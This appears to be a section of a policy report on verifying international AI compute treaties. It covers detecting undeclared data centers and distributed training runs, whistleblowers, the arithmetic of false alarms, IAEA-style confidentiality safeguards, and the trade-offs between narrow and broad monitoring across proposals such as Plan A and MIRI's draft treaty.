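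Random sampling lies between checking totals and full surveillance. Under Cankaya's plan, the tap records all the frontend traffic, but the operator keeps the recordings and the verifier sees only hashes and a few verdicts. How targeted this is depends on what the inspectors may ask. Cankaya wants the sealed room to be able to run any screening program, including ones written years after the traffic was recorded. Inspectors could then decide what to search for after the traffic was collected, as in bulk monitoring, even if only a tiny share of it ever entered the room. A treaty could instead limit the room to a fixed question, such as whether each computation stayed within the agreed size. Shavit's scheme collects much less, though the developer also has to keep the training transcripts.

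## Looking for undeclared compute

These checks on chip use all start from a list of declared sites. A company could pass every one of them and train its model in a building that isn't on the list, much as Iraq enriched uranium at sites inspectors didn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because better algorithms will let companies break the rules at smaller and smaller sites.

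### What a data center shows from outside

A large data center needs a high-capacity grid connection and, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Construction takes months and often requires permits that anyone can read. Once the site is running, it draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office or a shop.

Outsiders can learn a lot from these signs. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska holds about 199,000 H100-equivalents and supplies them with 237 MW. The estimate draws on satellite images, a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support, regulatory filings, and data on chip availability and efficiency.

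Thermal images can also show whether a site is running. The satellite company SatVu photographed a bitcoin-mining campus in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters, and the image showed heat from its cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). But bitcoin mines and AI data centers both give off heat, so a warm building could be either.

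### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten work out what a verifier could see at three sizes of site, assuming about 1 kW for each H100-equivalent.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centers worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Rows of tall cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
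| 100 | 100 kW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

Cooling is the best clue to an undeclared data center because a data center needs so much of it for its size. A 10 MW site fits in about 2,000 square meters. In the US, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. But cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW site uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and a 100 kW site fits in a 12-meter container.

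Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility can easily see a customer that draws 10 MW around the clock, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw that much. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A data center that draws 100 kW is one of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

The counts of data centers come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, which estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW (a 70 percent range). Scher and Thiergart use a single figure of about 500. The 2023 study probably missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves, and much has been built since. Even so, inspectors could plausibly look into a thousand or so large sites one by one, but not 30,000.

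Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). A program that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time.

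Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the program found, or how often it mistook another building for a data center. In a real search, those mistakes could take up most of the inspectors' time. If the program scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 buildings to rule out. The researchers acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this one study, which shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest size that can be detected. Analysts might find smaller sites with more effort, and intelligence agencies may already be able to.

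By November 2025, Epoch AI had located only about 15 percent of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A more thorough search might find more, because Epoch AI was looking for the largest sites and was still expanding its search. The rest probably includes many ordinary data centers that nobody has tried very hard to find.

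Whether a detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is good enough depends on how much training compute the rule allows. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 289 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and one with 1,000 would need eight years. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100s, which might look like a supermarket from above, could reach that limit in 29 days.

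More efficient chips will also make the limit less useful, because satellite detection depends on power and heat. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent, down from 1.2 kW now. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in roughly four months.

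### When the owner is hiding the site

An owner could try to hide a site in several ways, such as generating power there to stay out of the utility's records. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They also say that active concealment needs much more study, so these estimates are very uncertain.

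*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in detail whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Microsoft ran 864 servers underwater off the Orkney islands for two years, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial underwater data centers off Hainan. Power and cooling for a much larger cluster look manageable, but maintenance would be very hard.

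The study also estimates whether a thermal satellite could find the cluster. If it releases P watts of heat into water that flows at speed v through a cross-section of width w and depth d, the water warms by about

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d),

where c is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of water by one degree, about 4.2 million joules. In nearly still water, moving at 5 millimeters per second, 150 MW spread over a width of 300 meters and a depth of 35 meters would cause a rise of about 0.7°C. In summer, when only the top 10 meters mix, the rise would be 2.4°C. A satellite might notice either. In most open coastal water, stronger currents would keep the warming below the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C.

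Listening for the cluster isn't much easier. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and an underwater microphone could probably pick this up from 5 to 20 km away. That would usually put the microphone inside the suspected state's territorial sea, which extends 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum.

A verifier would have its best chance of finding the site while the state was building it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables the cluster would need. Cable-laying ships normally broadcast their positions. If the state finished the work before the treaty began, inspectors could only hope to find the site by spotting repair ships.

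Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely hide its chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Technicians could reach the machines, and trucks arriving at a factory wouldn't attract attention. This makes the verifier's job harder, because there are far more factories to watch than cable ships.

### Why there is no dust to collect

Nobody has a test for compute equivalent to the surface wipes that nuclear inspectors use. Inspectors who get into a suspicious building can wipe its surfaces for particles of enriched uranium, and even particles that are years old can show what kind of material was there.

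Enrichment processes a physical material, some of which escapes, whereas training moves electric charge around a chip and gives off heat that soon disperses. The trained model is a file. Even with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, it fits on a pocket-sized drive that someone could carry out. If the owner erased the machines before inspectors arrived, the chips would look the same as chips that had spent the year answering customers' questions.

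If the owner removed the chips too, inspectors would find an empty hall with heavy power cables and cooling pipes. They might also find meter readings or records of fuel deliveries, since a 10 MW site running for 289 days uses about 69 gigawatt-hours of electricity. These records wouldn't show whether the site had trained a model or mined bitcoin, so they would be weaker evidence than a uranium particle enriched to 60 percent, which directly contradicts a declaration of 5 percent.

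Shavit's scheme creates a trace on purpose by having each chip store hashes of the model in its memory. A chip that ended up at a secret site might still hold some of these hashes, unless its owner had disabled the logging software. A model released by a company could also be a clue if it was better than the company's declared training could explain, but a state that had trained a model in secret would presumably not release it.

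### What a site has to buy

Without a physical trace, a verifier has to rely more on what people write and say. Baker and colleagues suggest using the records of data center suppliers, since a data center contains many specialized components besides chips.

Orders for network equipment could help reveal undeclared compute. Teague and colleagues cite a reference design for an 8,192-chip cluster that uses 292 network switches. If someone ordered that many switches and had no declared data center, an inspector would have good reason to ask where they went. An inspector could ask the same about large chillers and transformers, although they have many other buyers. The IAEA similarly compares one country's exports of specialized steel with what the buyer reports.

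Supply records are most useful when they are independent of the chip register. A company that bought smuggled chips would still need switches to connect them, and it might have bought those openly. But a state with its own electronics industry could equip a secret site from domestic factories, and the verifier would then also need access to those factories' records.

Some hidden chips might be inside a declared site. Baker and colleagues propose checking that AI data centers don't have hidden rooms, much as IAEA inspectors compare a reprocessing plant with its design drawings. This check should take fairly little extra effort, because the inspectors are already in the building.

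### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large training run needs people on site to fix or replace faulty parts. Teague and colleagues give the example of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The technicians, electricians, guards and researchers would all know that the building existed.

Scher and Thiergart think that within a year governments could start using information from people, including spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors. For example, an inspector could ask a technician where a company had sent its old servers, then compare the answer with the chip register.

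A simple calculation makes whistleblowers look very powerful. Suppose 200 people know about a secret site and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup> ≈ 63 percent.

With 20 people, it is about 10 percent. Secrecy should therefore get harder as the site grows.

The 63 percent is probably too optimistic for a determined state, because its employees wouldn't decide independently whether to speak out. The government could choose loyal staff and threaten their families. Thousands of Iraqis worked on the bomb program, and the IAEA still didn't find it until after the war. But an opposition group did expose Iran's plant at Natanz. Whistleblowers can reveal a site that no satellite would pick out, but a verifier can't conclude much if none come forward.

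### Training spread over many sites

The search gets harder if the chips don't have to be in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) describes two ways to spread them out. A big company can link several of its own data centers, or many people can train a model together over the internet.

Linked data centers are still easy to see. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. The sites would draw an average of more than 800 MW each, so the verifier's main task would be to add up the compute that went into one model. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread training out this way.

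Training over the internet used to be impractical because chips had to exchange huge updates after every step. In newer methods, each participant trains a copy of the model for a while and then sends a compressed summary of what changed. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind. Participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each update more than 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes to about 2 gigabytes.

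The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so the run took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent scored by Llama 2 70B. Meta trained Llama 2 70B in the usual way and released it in 2023. The newer model scored slightly lower than Llama 2 70B on some other tests.

*Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run that needed even less special hardware. In 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. They got 63 percent of the efficiency of a normal H100 cluster. By the usual formula, the run took about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

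These runs fall short of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by factors of about 200 and 4,000. But both exceed 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring, and Covenant-72B used nearly half the compute at which the ban would begin. A verifier enforcing a lower threshold would therefore have to worry about scattered chips sooner.

Neither run was secret, which made it much easier to recruit participants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty, has since studied secret runs in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The draft let anyone keep up to 16 H100s unregistered, so someone could in principle connect many small groups of chips. MIRI therefore added a limit on memory. Its simulations suggest that this limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale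 run and require five times as many groups.

MIRI thinks such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret, because technicians would have to visit each of its tens of thousands of nodes. That seems reasonable for a frontier-scale run. But the simulations extrapolate from much smaller experiments, and the argument depends on governments finding nearly all existing chips when the treaty begins.

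*The Closing Window* (2026) lists what governments could do if a memory limit weren't enough. They could lower the size at which owners must register their chips, so that the rule would apply to many more owners. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious data-transfer patterns, though a competent evader might disguise them. Or they could leave the problem to intelligence agencies. Each of these would collect more information about people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

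Ansari reports a more skeptical view from a researcher named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control over computing infrastructure. Ansari thinks supporters of compute governance have to answer this argument, and that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. The published distributed runs are still far from that point.

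### Narrowing the search with a chip balance

The eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare differ in which searches they include. Few of them would monitor communications or researchers' careers.

| Search | Targeted or broad? | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Broad, but mostly about buildings | 6 |
| Power monitoring | Targeted at a single site, broad if it covers every customer | 5 |
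| Whistleblower protections | Targeted, because people choose to come forward | 5 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Targeted for interviews at a named site, broad for spying | 4 |
| Signals intelligence, such as monitoring network traffic | Broad | 2 |
| Monitoring where researchers work | Broad | 2 |

Collecting supply records would also be a targeted form of monitoring if a treaty listed the components that sellers had to report. But some broad collection is hard to avoid, because nobody knows in advance where an undeclared site is.

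A reliable chip balance limits how much a verifier needs to search for undeclared compute. In the worst case, a million missing H100s could all be in one place and perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within days. If only 10,000 were missing, the same run would take most of a year, and they could fill at most one hidden site big enough for satellites to pick out reliably.

The balance also gives inspectors somewhere to start. About 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips were missing, so inspectors could begin with its invoices, its customers and the power use of buildings connected to it, instead of scanning a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip went to a monitored site, governments would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. A secret chip factory could make further searches necessary, but they consider one infeasible for frontier chips today, and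 it would be larger and easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, which did most of the computing in the *Agora* run. A register of those cards would have to cover millions of homes, so a treaty with a very low threshold might need broad collection even with an accurate count of AI chips.

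## Comparing a narrow set of signals with broad monitoring

Inspectors who look widely enough to find a violation will also see things unrelated to the treaty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out, which would be useful in an attack.

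A deal therefore has to meet two conditions. The monitoring must make it likely enough that cheating will come to light, and it must not give the other side too large a military advantage. Coe and Vaynman put this into a model of two states, one of which might arm in secret. In the simplest case there are no inspectors, only spies and satellites. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state has reason to keep the deal if

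(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, k is what the attempt costs, and G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than with no deal. τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, the right-hand side is 3, and the deal holds only if τ is at least 22 percent. If spies and satellites would notice only 10 percent of attempts, the state has to let inspectors in for the deal to hold. But if the inspectors' findings would also help the other side win a war, that side may read them and then break the deal.

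Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections before 2003, and Coe and Vaynman say it did so because it feared the US would use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Other governments could never be sure that Iraq's weapons programs had ended, and this uncertainty contributed to the war. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to keep Germany weaker, while Britain refused them because they might reveal its own weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleship building, which spies could check without inspections.

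Nuclear inspectors have to get close because civilian and military nuclear work look alike, but they learn little about the rest of the country because nuclear technology has few other uses (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). AI inspectors may lack this advantage. *Dual Use Deception*, the paper that makes this argument, compared 24 weapon technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armies and economies use them. States have almost never managed to control technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses look alike, such as drones and cyber weapons. The paper calls this combination the "dead zone".

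An AI chip looks the same whether it is training a model or running one, and a single data center may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency. That would put AI in the dead zone or close to it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a slightly more hopeful assessment, because a large cluster is at least a visible industrial site with a concentrated supply chain. Even so, a verifier would need measurements that reveal little beyond whether a company is following the rule.

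Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a treaty much like the reference rule. The US and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors follow it. Even routine figures could reveal secrets. A series of compute totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until it had better AI to analyze them.

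Daley therefore concludes that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A state that fears what a rival's AI could infer from shared data will hand over less. With less data, the rival is less certain and asks for more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

Daley wants verifiers to slow this cycle with "filterability", a design in which the inspected side can check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Lawfare suggests cryptographic tools that, like zero-knowledge proofs, show the other side only a result. Filtering is fairly easy for a meter that reports one number but much harder for a sealed room that can run any future program on stored traffic, because nobody knows yet what those programs might reveal. Daley admits that filtering may not work against a determined state.

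### How safeguards protect secrets

The IAEA has had to live with the same trade-off since the 1970s. Its model safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, limits both what inspectors learn and what they may do with it:

- Under paragraph 8, the agency may require only the minimum information it needs.
- Under paragraph 5, it may share confidential details only with its Board and with staff who need them for safeguards work.
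- Under paragraph 9, a state can object to a particular inspector, and the agency then has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the matter goes to the Board.
- Under paragraph 76, inspectors on routine visits may go only to agreed strategic points and look at the accounting records.

The Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, gives inspectors access to many more places, so it needed more protections. Article 7 lets a state shield secrets during a visit, including details that would help someone build a weapon. This is known as "managed access", and the state can't use it to stop inspectors from establishing whether undeclared nuclear material is there. Article 15 requires strict rules on confidentiality, including procedures for breaches, and the Board reviews them periodically. Article 4 bars the agency from checking the additional declarations "mechanistically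 or systematically", so it has to use its broad access selectively.

An AI verifier could copy most of this. For example, if an inspector wants to confirm that a particular chip is in its declared place, the operator could cover the screens and the labels on nearby racks, let the inspector test the chip's identity, and check the note the inspector takes out of the building.

Confidentiality rules don't always prevent leaks, however. The Reuters report in November 2026 on Iran's new enrichment plant drew on a confidential IAEA document. Such a leak does limited harm because a report alone isn't enough to enrich uranium, whereas a rival could start using a leaked training method almost immediately. AI inspectors therefore have more reason than nuclear inspectors to leave the raw data where it is and take away only the results of their checks.

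### Ten million workloads or 1,200 checks

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state may miss an attempt to arm but never raises a false alarm. Real monitors do, and how many they raise depends heavily on how much they monitor.

The following figures are invented to illustrate this. A broad system screens ten million workloads a year and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them. A narrow system checks 300 sites four times a year, and 1 percent of its checks give a false alarm. In each case, the system catches four of five real violations, and every alarm takes five working days to investigate.

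| | Broad screening | Site checks |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked in a year | 10,000,000 | 1,200 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 12 |
| Real violations found | 4 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.04 percent | 25 percent |
| Days of investigation | about 50,000 | 80 |

The site checks produce far fewer false alarms, although each check is ten times as likely to raise one. Investigating the broad system's alarms would take more than three times the 14,302 days IAEA staff spent in the field in 2023. To get down to 12 false alarms, the broad system could wrongly flag only one in about 830,000 workloads. Ten million is also a low number of workloads. If every customer request counted as one, a fleet handling 17 billion requests a day would produce 17 million false alarms a day at the same rate.

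Besides taking time, false alarms would require investigators to open the work of up to 10,000 innocent customers. Between rival governments, each alarm could be taken as an accusation, and a state that had cheated could easily claim that its alarm was false too. Baker and colleagues see a related problem with any method that relies on sampling or approximation, since a small violation may be indistinguishable from statistical noise.

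The comparison favors site checks, though, because it assumes that both systems find the same four violations. Inspectors who visit 300 listed sites can't find a training run at a site that isn't on the list. The broad system could also give each flagged workload a second, independent test. If that test wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, only about 100 false alarms would remain, but the verifier would have had to look more closely at all 10,000 flagged workloads.

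### When a cheater knows the test

If inspectors rely on a few known signals, a cheater can disguise only those. Iraq planned its crash program around the gap between inspections, and researchers have disguised AI training well enough to fool some power and activity detectors. A company that knew exactly how inspectors would judge its power readings could keep adjusting its software until the readings no longer raised suspicion.

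Choosing tests at random makes cheating easier to catch without much extra data collection. Suppose inspectors have five tests and a company has learned to fool four of them. If the inspectors always used one of those four, the company would never fail. If they picked a test at random on each of four visits, the company would have only a 41 percent chance of passing every time (0.8<sup>4</sup>). Similarly, the IAEA can vary the timing of its visits, since paragraph 84 of INFCIRC/153 allows it to make some routine inspections at random and without notice.

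Adding independent layers also helps. A cheater would have to defeat all six layers of evidence that Baker and colleagues propose. But more layers also bring more false alarms. For example, the layers might be independent, each with a 30 percent chance of catching a violation and a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at each of the 1,200 checks.

| When inspectors raise an alarm | Chance of catching a violation | False alarms in 1,200 checks |
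|---|---|---|
| One layer, used alone | 30 percent | 12 |
| Any one of six layers | 88 percent | 70 |
| At least two of six layers | 58 percent | about 2 |

If inspectors wait until two layers indicate a violation, they catch nearly twice as many violations as with a single layer and have far fewer false alarms. This is probably the best argument for moderate breadth. But real layers are never fully independent. A government that controls a data center may also control its guards, its electricity records and the staff whom inspectors interview, so it could defeat several layers at once.

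Six layers of monitoring at declared sites also do little to detect undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues divide verification into subgoals, such as accounting for known data centers and ruling out hidden ones, and point out that a cheater will exploit the weakest. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations at declared sites but only 20 percent at hidden sites, a sensible cheater would build a hidden site, and the chance of detection would be 20 percent. After a certain point, another sensor in a declared data center therefore helps less than a better count of chips.

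However many layers of monitoring there are, someone has to decide how much verification is enough. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the US and the Soviet Union negotiated over on-site inspections to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year, and the US asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

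Opponents of a test ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. This was physically possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects similar arguments about compute thresholds, because anyone who dislikes a treaty can present each imaginable evasion as proof that the treaty can't be verified. To make this harder, Daley suggests that experts trusted by both sides test possible evasions against agreed scenarios and publish the remaining uncertainty, but not instructions for cheating. International scientists did something like this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades.

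### The case for letting everyone look

Some researchers think a few signals would measure the wrong thing. In July 2026, a staff member at METR, which tests AI models, argued for "total research transparency" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Under this proposal, anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, such as training code and experimental results, and could run the same experiments. Model parameters and customer data would stay protected.

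The argument draws on METR's experience of producing a report on the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. METR had to choose its questions in advance and show how each related to that risk. It couldn't make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

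Full openness would let outsiders notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. It would also make rules easier to enforce, because competitors' researchers, who have the expertise and a motive to find fault, could see at once if a company ignored one.

This is a good argument about rules that nobody knows how to write yet. Inspectors can use a targeted indicator only after someone has decided what it should indicate, and much of AI safety hasn't reached that stage. The argument is weaker for the reference rule, because a verifier doesn't need to read a company's code to check whether it declared a large training run.

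Plan A, a recommendation from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes this openness part of a treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes the plan. The US and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to licensed data centers that both sides could audit. The technology for monitoring these centers would take one or two years to prepare. Companies would keep developing AI there, under a capability limit that the two countries would raise together. By the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on safety.

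The plan's designers estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, but the remainder isn't negligible. A country with five million H100-equivalents that hid 1.5 percent of them would have 75,000, which could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 39 days. The designers accept that secret projects may exist. They calculate that a project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and they intend the plan to have served its purpose by then.

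Publishing research openly could shorten that decade. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers who publish freely might discover an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous, and that a secret project could then use it too. The plan's supporters reply that it includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

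### Trade secrets, privacy and surveillance

Planned Obsolescence concedes that total transparency would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property. The US would also give up much of its lead over China. The author expects the world to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditors, which METR is working on.

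For ordinary users the main worry is privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that under Plan A governments would install optical taps that let them read most of what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer. The plan allows some services to keep no record of what users write, but the critique reports that these would be capped worldwide at 100,000 H100-equivalents, while another 100 million would offer weaker protection and up to 100 billion would offer none. Fully private use would therefore get about a millionth of the total. If businesses, engineers and political campaigns all rely on AI by then, as the plan predicts, the taps would expose almost everything they do.

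The plan's supporters reply that it would still work with far more private use, that surveillance would be worse in the other futures the group has considered, and that spreading frontier AI across more companies and countries makes abuse harder. These points are reasonable but don't fully answer the critic, because two governments that had already installed the taps could later drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the deal. A tap that physically can't pass on readable text would be harder to misuse than one whose operators have promised not to read it.

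Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would monitor people as well as machines. It would ban research that makes general AI more capable, and governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

Their reason is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year. A verifier that has to watch clusters of 10,000 chips today would have to watch clusters of about 370 after three years and 41 after five. Eventually it would need to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore think that monitoring a fairly small group of researchers now avoids having to monitor nearly everyone later.

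Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the tracking of researchers and that verification could leak sensitive information. They answer that without a treaty, a few people might control a superintelligence, and that this would be a greater danger to freedom. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is near have much less reason to accept these risks.

Baker and colleagues design their proposal to limit the danger. They would verify only computing that uses thousands of chips for months, vet and restrict the taps, and require several parties to approve any enforcement built into the chips. They also warn that governments could abuse lie detectors, even if better ones made interviews more useful.

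### From narrow to broad

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests an International AI Agency that would monitor how well countries regulate their own developers. Companies would tell their governments about large training runs, and auditors would get anonymized reports from the largest data centers. In one version, an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

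AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes broad monitoring, with inspectors stationed alongside the staff of AI companies and data centers. The inspectors would have access to hardware, research projects and digital information, and could question employees about their work.

| Proposal | What the verifier would collect | Whose information | Breadth |
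|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Notices of large training runs, a chip register, anonymized usage reports | The largest developers and data centers | Narrow |
| Daley's example treaty | Declarations, chip inventories, protected records of chip use, visits when something looks wrong | Operators of large clusters | Narrow, if the records can be filtered |
| Baker and colleagues | Six kinds of evidence, including power, network data, interviews and intelligence | Operators using thousands of chips, and their staff | Middle |
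| AI Frontiers | Digital information, hardware, research projects, employees' answers | AI companies, data centers and their staff | Broad |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | The location and use of any group of more than 16 H100s, and what researchers work on | Most owners of AI chips, and thousands of researchers or more | Broad |
| Plan A | Nearly all AI research, and most use of AI | Everyone who develops AI, and most people who use it | Broadest |

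How broad a verification scheme must be depends mostly on the rule it checks. Belfield and Daley mainly want governments to know about very large training runs, and a few kinds of records can provide much of that information. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI from becoming more capable by any route, and no measurement of hardware can confirm that it has stopped. Under Plan A, governments would keep deciding which kinds of research are safe, so they would need to know what research is being done. A government that only wanted to know about very large training runs would have little reason to pay for the monitoring that the other two aims require.

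A treaty can also keep its own monitoring narrow and rely on governments to watch more broadly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* describes how national intelligence agencies give the IAEA tips about possible secret sites, which inspectors then investigate. An AI inspectorate could work the same way without running its own surveillance system. But the tips come from governments with their own interests, and Russia and others complained about this when the IAEA began to judge states as a whole.

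### What governments and companies have accepted so far

In September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Companies that have long restricted outside access are thus allowing some. But each will hire its own auditor under an American arrangement, so China would have little reason to trust the results.

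The US and China have talked about AI but have not agreed on any checks. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two governments to use their September meeting to gain time for AI safety to catch up. Afterward the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China, in its account, referred to keeping AI under human control. Neither side mentioned inspecting the other's data centers.

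On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global framework, but his appeal doesn't bind governments.

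As of early December 2026, none of these steps creates international inspections of AI computing. The closest thing in operation is Nvidia's location software, which serves American export controls.

Governments and companies have accepted light monitoring, and research on arms control suggests this is normal. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University in Sweden, finds some tendency for more dangerous weapons to get stricter verification. It recommends that AI rules begin with less intrusive measures and add more mechanisms rather than deeper inspections. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that rivals often reach agreements when a change of leader or social unrest makes the future uncertain. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring as a hedge, while those that had expected deception from each other take a chance on intensive verification. The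 US and China look more like the second kind, so it isn't obvious that light monitoring would satisfy them.

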